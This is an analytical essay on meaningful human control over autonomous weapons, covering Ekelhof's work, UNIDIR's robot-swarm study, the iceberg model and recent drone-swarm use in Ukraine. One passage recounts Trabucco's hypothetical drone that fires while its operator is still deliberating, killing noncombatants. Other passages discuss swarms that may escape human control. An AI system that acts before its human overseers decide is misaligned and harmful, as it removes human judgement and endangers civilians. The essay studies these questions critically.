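Roff is right about the early texts, and Article 36's paper from the same month supports this. But Ekelhof was complaining about how people typically used the phrase, and Roff agrees that academics, politicians and campaigners have misunderstood it for ten years. The one real disagreement left is that Article 36 wants all the information brought together in a single informed judgement before somebody activates the weapon, while Ekelhof doubts that military practice works like that. In her example, the person who released the bomb was not one of the people who understood the compound.

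### A scale with a default

Amoroso and Tamburrini, a lawyer and a philosopher of science, prefer fixed rules. They adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
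5. A program selects and attacks targets within a mission that people set at the start, with no further human involvement.

Every weapon would have to meet level 1 or 2 unless states had agreed on an exception. Exceptions would be "if-then" rules about the mission, where it takes place and how the weapon works. For example, if a weapon only defends against incoming objects and its surroundings are orderly enough, level 4 would be enough. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering or learning, would call for more human control. The 2021 version rules out level 5, unless the limits on space and time are so tight that people have in effect chosen the target.

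The authors derive these rules from three roles they think a human must fill: catching mistakes that the machine would miss, answering for crimes, and ensuring that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death. Unlike Ekelhof's proposal, theirs therefore sets a minimum that a weapon can fail to meet.

The F-16 strike she describes appears to pass at level 1, since people selected the compound and a pilot started the attack. But it would also pass if the vetting had been careless and the commander rushed. The scale describes how work is divided between people and machines and leaves out how people divide it among themselves, which is Ekelhof's subject. The two approaches could be used together fairly easily.

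Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept level 3 for an autonomous weapon sent against a planned target. At that level, the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed that would make the attack unlawful. The F-16 pilot in Ekelhof's example cannot confirm this through thick cloud. If the check is necessary when a machine selects the target, it is hard to see why civilians should go without it when a pilot carries out the attack.

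The default is also politically difficult because states would have to agree on every exception, and the record of the CCW talks gives little reason to expect that. Amoroso and Tamburrini foresaw trouble in those talks and raised the possibility of a separate treaty.

### When software shares the decision

Ekelhof's aside about "technologies" has become more important since 2018. Trabucco imagines a drone that warns its operator that an enemy vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die. Like Ekelhof, Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only about the operator. She also looks at earlier decisions by the developers who set limits on the software's behaviour and the planner who allowed the drone to strike in that area. But she does not claim that all these stages together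 amount to meaningful human control.

Ekelhof also points out that whoever designs an operator's screen can influence an attack without being in the chain of command. An operator may react differently to a screen showing a 95 percent chance that the target is an enemy than to one stressing the 5 percent chance that it is not.

In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) calls the general phenomenon distributed agency. In Ekelhof's F-16 case, each decision can be attributed to a person or a machine. Bode argues that this no longer works once people and software share the thinking, because the capacity to decide then arises from their interaction and does not belong to either separately. For example, if an analyst approves the top entry on a list ranked by a program, it is unclear how much of the choice was the analyst's. People tend to trust such outputs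 too readily, especially under stress. Bode places working arrangements on a spectrum, from those that leave more room for human agency to those that leave more for the machine's, but the spectrum is illustrative and cannot yet be used for measurement.

Wood (2025) is more hopeful, arguing in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people can use these systems as extensions of their own will and so keep control and responsibility. That seems plausible for a commander who knows what the software will do with an order, but much less so for one who only approves its recommendations.

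Bode's most practical suggestion, in *Emerging Norms*, is that governments and armed forces should spell out what each human in the process is there to achieve, such as correcting errors or slowing a decision down, and give that job to specific people. This would improve Ekelhof's account even where no AI is involved. For the F-16 strike, it would mean naming the person who has to notice if somebody moves into the compound between the commander's approval and the bomb's release.

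## Command and control of robot swarms: the UNIDIR work

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate their own actions to carry out a shared task. Their software divides up work that officers and crews would otherwise divide among themselves. Ekelhof thinks of control as something many people share, so swarms raise a difficult question for her about whether it still makes sense to talk of human control when much of the sharing is between machines.

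Ekelhof studied the command and control of robot swarms at UNIDIR with Giacomo Persi Paoli. The institute released their study, *Swarm Robotics*, on 8 April 2020. In its press release, *The Advent of Robotic Swarms Will Further Complicate Multilateral Negotiations* (2020), UNIDIR presented the study as an aid to the CCW's expert group, which was about to spend two years working on rules for autonomous weapons.

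### Asking experts about an untried weapon

Between October and December 2019, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli reviewed the literature, held 21 interviews and then ran a focus group of 15 specialists in Washington on 3 December. They consulted officers, roboticists, military researchers and staff of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. All the experts they name worked for American or European organisations, although the study also discusses Chinese and Turkish swarms. Its footnotes cite most interviews anonymously, so a reader can't tell which engineer made which judgement.

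They had little choice of method because they found no military swarm in service to observe. Engineers can explain what has worked in a laboratory and why the rest is hard, but they know much less about how a tired junior officer will use a swarm when the radio is jammed. Experts also disagreed on how many robots make a swarm, with some saying two and others at least 40.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli defined swarms by coordination instead of size. By that definition, the 1,218 drones in Intel's light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics were probably not a swarm, because an outside computer controlled each one.

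### Command, control and the tactical level

Diplomats had argued for years about human control while paying little attention to "command and control", a concept armed forces already use. In the study, command is the "what", the authority to decide and to assign missions, and control is the "how", which includes passing on orders, organising people to carry them out, and checking the results so that the commander can decide again.

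Both happen at three levels. Strategic command turns a political aim into military objectives. Operational command turns those objectives into concrete tasks for the forces in a theatre of war. Tactical command directs the units and weapons that may meet the enemy. (The boundaries move a bit. In Russian practice a brigade is usually tactical, but one that could decide a war may count as a strategic asset.)

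A swarm operates at the tactical level. Before launching it, people set the objectives, develop the targets and choose the weapon. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest that, after launch, one could say the swarm exercises tactical control over its own parts.

In the military definition, control is a commander's authority and carries responsibility for implementing orders, whereas swarm engineers use the word for algorithms. The study calls the two uses similar, and they do describe similar jobs, but an algorithm cannot answer for positioning boats badly, as a lieutenant must. Following principles that states adopted in 2019, the study insists that accountability stays with people, but it does not work out which person answers for a decision that a dozen robots reached jointly.

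### Three layers on an invented patrol

The study separates the orders people give, the control architecture that determines who receives them, and the method by which the robots coordinate their work. An invented example shows how these fit together. Suppose that twelve unmanned boats guard a harbour entrance overnight, with one officer in charge. (The US Navy project CARACaS, which the study describes, gave boats a similar task.)

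The officer can mark a box on the chart, set an end time of 06:00, and order the boats to search the box and follow any vessel they cannot identify. She can't just tell them to keep the harbour safe, because swarm software in 2019 could not carry out orders as broad as "take that hill". Most of her influence comes from decisions like these, which she makes before the boats leave. The US Air Force had to adjust to this when it tested Perdix, a swarm of 103 small drones. Planners asked for a flight plan for every drone, but the drones chose their paths in flight, so the swarm needed a box of airspace instead.

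Under a centralised control architecture, the order goes to one boat, which gives each of the others a sector to search. If that boat sinks, another with the right equipment can take over. Under hierarchical control, the order might go to three squad leaders, each of which instructs three boats. Under ensemble-level control, the officer broadcasts to all twelve boats and each works out its own part. Under behavioural control, every boat has a library of programmed behaviours, such as "search" or "trail", and the officer picks one or lets the boats switch according to what their sensors detect. Designers chose the architecture long before the mission, and their choice limits what she can do.

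At 02:00 the boats detect an unknown vessel. In a leader-follower swarm, the lead boat sends boat 7 after it. In a consensus swarm, the boats vote or hold an auction. If each boat bids according to its distance and fuel, boat 7 may win because it is 400 metres away with a full tank. In other swarms, the robots compare the benefits and drawbacks of possible actions, or coordinate without messages by reacting to their neighbours, as starlings do.

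While the radio works, the officer can shrink the box, change the behaviour or call the boats home, but she can't steer twelve boats at once or check every bid. The designers could have required her approval before boat 7 sets off. In CODE, a DARPA project, the vehicles propose actions and a supervisor accepts or rejects them, though the project's manager did not regard it as a swarm. If somebody jams the link, the officer's only remaining control is the limits she set beforehand.

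Three boats that each follow a rule to stay near the vessel and away from one another could end up blocking the channel, even though nobody ordered a blockade and no boat has a rule about one. Engineers call this emergent behaviour. The officer can stop the blockade only once she notices what the boats are doing together.

### What each design costs

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli ranked the architectures on resilience, predictability, the operator's influence, speed and technical sophistication. They devised the scale themselves, and the rankings are relative judgements, not measurements.

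None of the architectures does best on everything. A centralised swarm is fairly predictable because a detailed order passes through one robot, but losing that robot may cripple the swarm. An ensemble-level swarm keeps going when it loses members and needs little bandwidth, but it is harder for the operator to predict and influence. Behavioural control avoids part of this problem because programmers write the responses in advance, but this doesn't help when the swarm meets a situation they did not think of.

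The right balance therefore depends on the mission. Resilience and speed may matter most in an attack meant to overwhelm air defences, while predictability may matter more than speed against soft targets. An enemy who jams radios gives armed forces a reason to prefer the designs that people can least predict and influence, an unpleasant consequence that the study does not state.

### Is an unpredictable swarm controllable?

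The study's main finding is that people can't steer every robot in a swarm, so control has to shift to the swarm as a whole. That would be easier if engineers could work out a group's behaviour from the rules for one robot, but the study found no general method for this. It concluded that a swarm may escape human control in some circumstances, but that this isn't inevitable.

One expert said that a swarm is inherently unpredictable, so people cannot meaningfully control it. Some participants in the CCW talks had made the same point about unpredictability in 2016. Others replied that people can predict some simple group behaviours, or that careful design and modelling can make control possible.

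A single controllable swarm is enough to show that swarms need not be uncontrollable, and twelve boats under a lead boat within a marked area would probably qualify. The sceptics have a better case against large, leaderless swarms with emergent coordination, and the study gives them considerable support. It reports that predicting how such a swarm will behave may be possible only in limited circumstances, and that many developers worried about military use of these designs in particular.

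The remaining dispute is about how much someone has to predict to be in control. The officer can know that no boat should leave the harbour without knowing which one will follow a trawler. If the boats are armed, however, she needs to know what they might fire at, and she can work that out from the box only if she knows what will enter it before 06:00.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recommend that armed forces test swarms in realistic conditions, including against an adversary, and adapt their doctrine. They also recommend that states start legal reviews as early as possible, even while they are only studying a new weapon, and that the CCW use near-term technologies such as swarms to make its discussion of human control more concrete. The study ends largely with questions, including how long people should trust a swarm they cannot interrupt and how they would notice a hack. Some states wanted direct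 control at all times and others thought that setting limits beforehand could be enough, but Ekelhof and Persi Paoli do not take a side.

### Swarms in 2025 and 2026

The 2020 UNIDIR paper described robotic swarms as "not yet operational". That description is now out of date, though the extent depends on what counts as a swarm.

Ukraine routinely sends small swarms against Russian targets, according to a 2025 Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder. One drone maps a route to a Russian position and two others carry explosives. A person marks the area to attack, and software from the company Swarmer lets the drones determine which one strikes and when. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), drawing on the same report, adds that some units have launched up to eight drones together and tests have involved 25.

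Robert Tollast, an analyst at the London defence think tank RUSI, takes a different view. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), he writes that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields, and that current technology mostly lets one operator direct many vehicles. In *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*, a 2026 AFP report published by Kyiv Post, the head of a Ukrainian defence AI centre also said swarms were in a testing phase.

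Much of this disagreement is about what "swarm" means. Three drones that decide among themselves which one attacks meet Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's definition, while Tollast has in mind groups that react collectively to new situations. Ukraine's Arms Monitor cites a figure of more than 100,000 combat missions with Swarmer's technology since April 2024, but not all of them were necessarily swarm attacks. Small swarms are evidently being used in combat, but large ones still seem to be some way off.

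The war in Ukraine has borne out some of the study's practical warnings. The study cautioned that swarms would not necessarily be cheap, and Ukrainska Pravda reports that swarm drones cost more than ordinary ones. At one stage the drones also exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network. However, drones that coordinate over short distances are less exposed to jamming.

Swarmer describes a true swarm as having no leader and no single point of failure, which is close to the ensemble-level design that worried developers in 2019. Accounts of human control differ slightly. Swarmer's American chief executive, Alex Fink, told AFP that people still choose the targets, while the Wall Street Journal reported that a person marks an area. Marking an area is much the same as choosing a target if the area contains one known Russian position, but not if it is in a village.

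Forecasts about drone swarms have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. Tollast cites a 2007 study according to which nobody could reliably control more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy, and says that 100 drones are possible today. Britain's defence secretary said in February 2019 that swarming drones would be in service by the end of that year. In its current investment plan, Britain still promises "operational impact" from swarms.

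Chinese state television showed a truck-launched swarm system, Atlas, in March 2026. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, reports a state manufacturer's claim that China is moving from small demonstrations to systematic deployment, though the manufacturer and the state newspaper that published the article both have reasons to say so. Peck (2026), in *US Air Force seeks ‘rapidly deployable’ drone swarms for base security*, reported that in September the US Air Force was looking for swarms to guard its bases. Guarding a perimeter was among the expected uses described in the 2020 study.

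### The iceberg

In *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force*, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) use a picture of an iceberg to present the argument of Ekelhof's thesis to people in the CCW debate. The attack is the visible tip, and the decisions that lead to it, beginning with the political decision to intervene, lie below the water.

Each decision has a military explanation on one side and the legal considerations on the other. UNIDIR's *El elemento humano en las decisiones sobre el uso de la fuerza* (2023), the Spanish edition, sets them out as follows:

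- **Strategic level:** Commanders set the objectives and the desired end state, the types of target that forces may attack, and the rules of engagement. There is also a threshold for expected civilian casualties, above which an operation needs special approval from higher up. The legal note warns readers not to confuse this threshold with the rule of proportionality.
- **Operational level:** This covers target development, the commander's approval and the choice of weapons, much as in NATO's targeting process.
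- **Tactical level:** Units plan the mission in detail, including what to do if they lose communications. They then go through the same six steps as the F-16 pilot, and may suspend or cancel the attack.

Of the 24 entries, 18 come before the unit starts to carry out the mission, including the political decisions at the base. Delegates who call for "human control" can use the picture to point to the entries they mean, which makes it more useful in a negotiation than a doctoral thesis. But it does not show which entries matter most or which a machine could take over. It leaves out self-defence, as Ekelhof's 2018 article does, and direct combat between forces.

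UNIDIR soon used the iceberg in six exercises, held between September 2020 and June 2021 with 198 experts from 75 countries, some of them nominated by their governments. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) describes how the experts considered four imaginary attacks in a land war. For each step, from finding the target to assessing the strike, they chose among direct human control, a machine that needs approval, a machine under supervision and a machine acting on its own.

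The experts did not reach consensus. On average, they accepted more autonomy for finding and tracking a target than for the final checks or the attack. When the target's location was known and the risk to civilians was low, they split almost evenly among the four options for the attack. They thought the right degree of autonomy at one step may depend on how much the machine does at the steps before and after it. This fits Ekelhof's case for looking at the whole process, although the organisers collected the scores to start discussion, not as statistical evidence.

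After a trial run, the organisers limited the exercises to the tip of the iceberg to leave time for detail, and planned a second series on the part below the water. They also excluded decision-support software for planning, so the first series left out most of what the picture was meant to highlight. No expert from China, Israel or Turkey took part.

This work reached the CCW talks most clearly through *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2021 summary of the institute's research for the expert group. In it, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) cite both 2020 publications and call the human element "distributed and context dependent," the same words *Swarm Robotics* had used about military command and control. It is less clear how far governments took up the idea in their own proposals.
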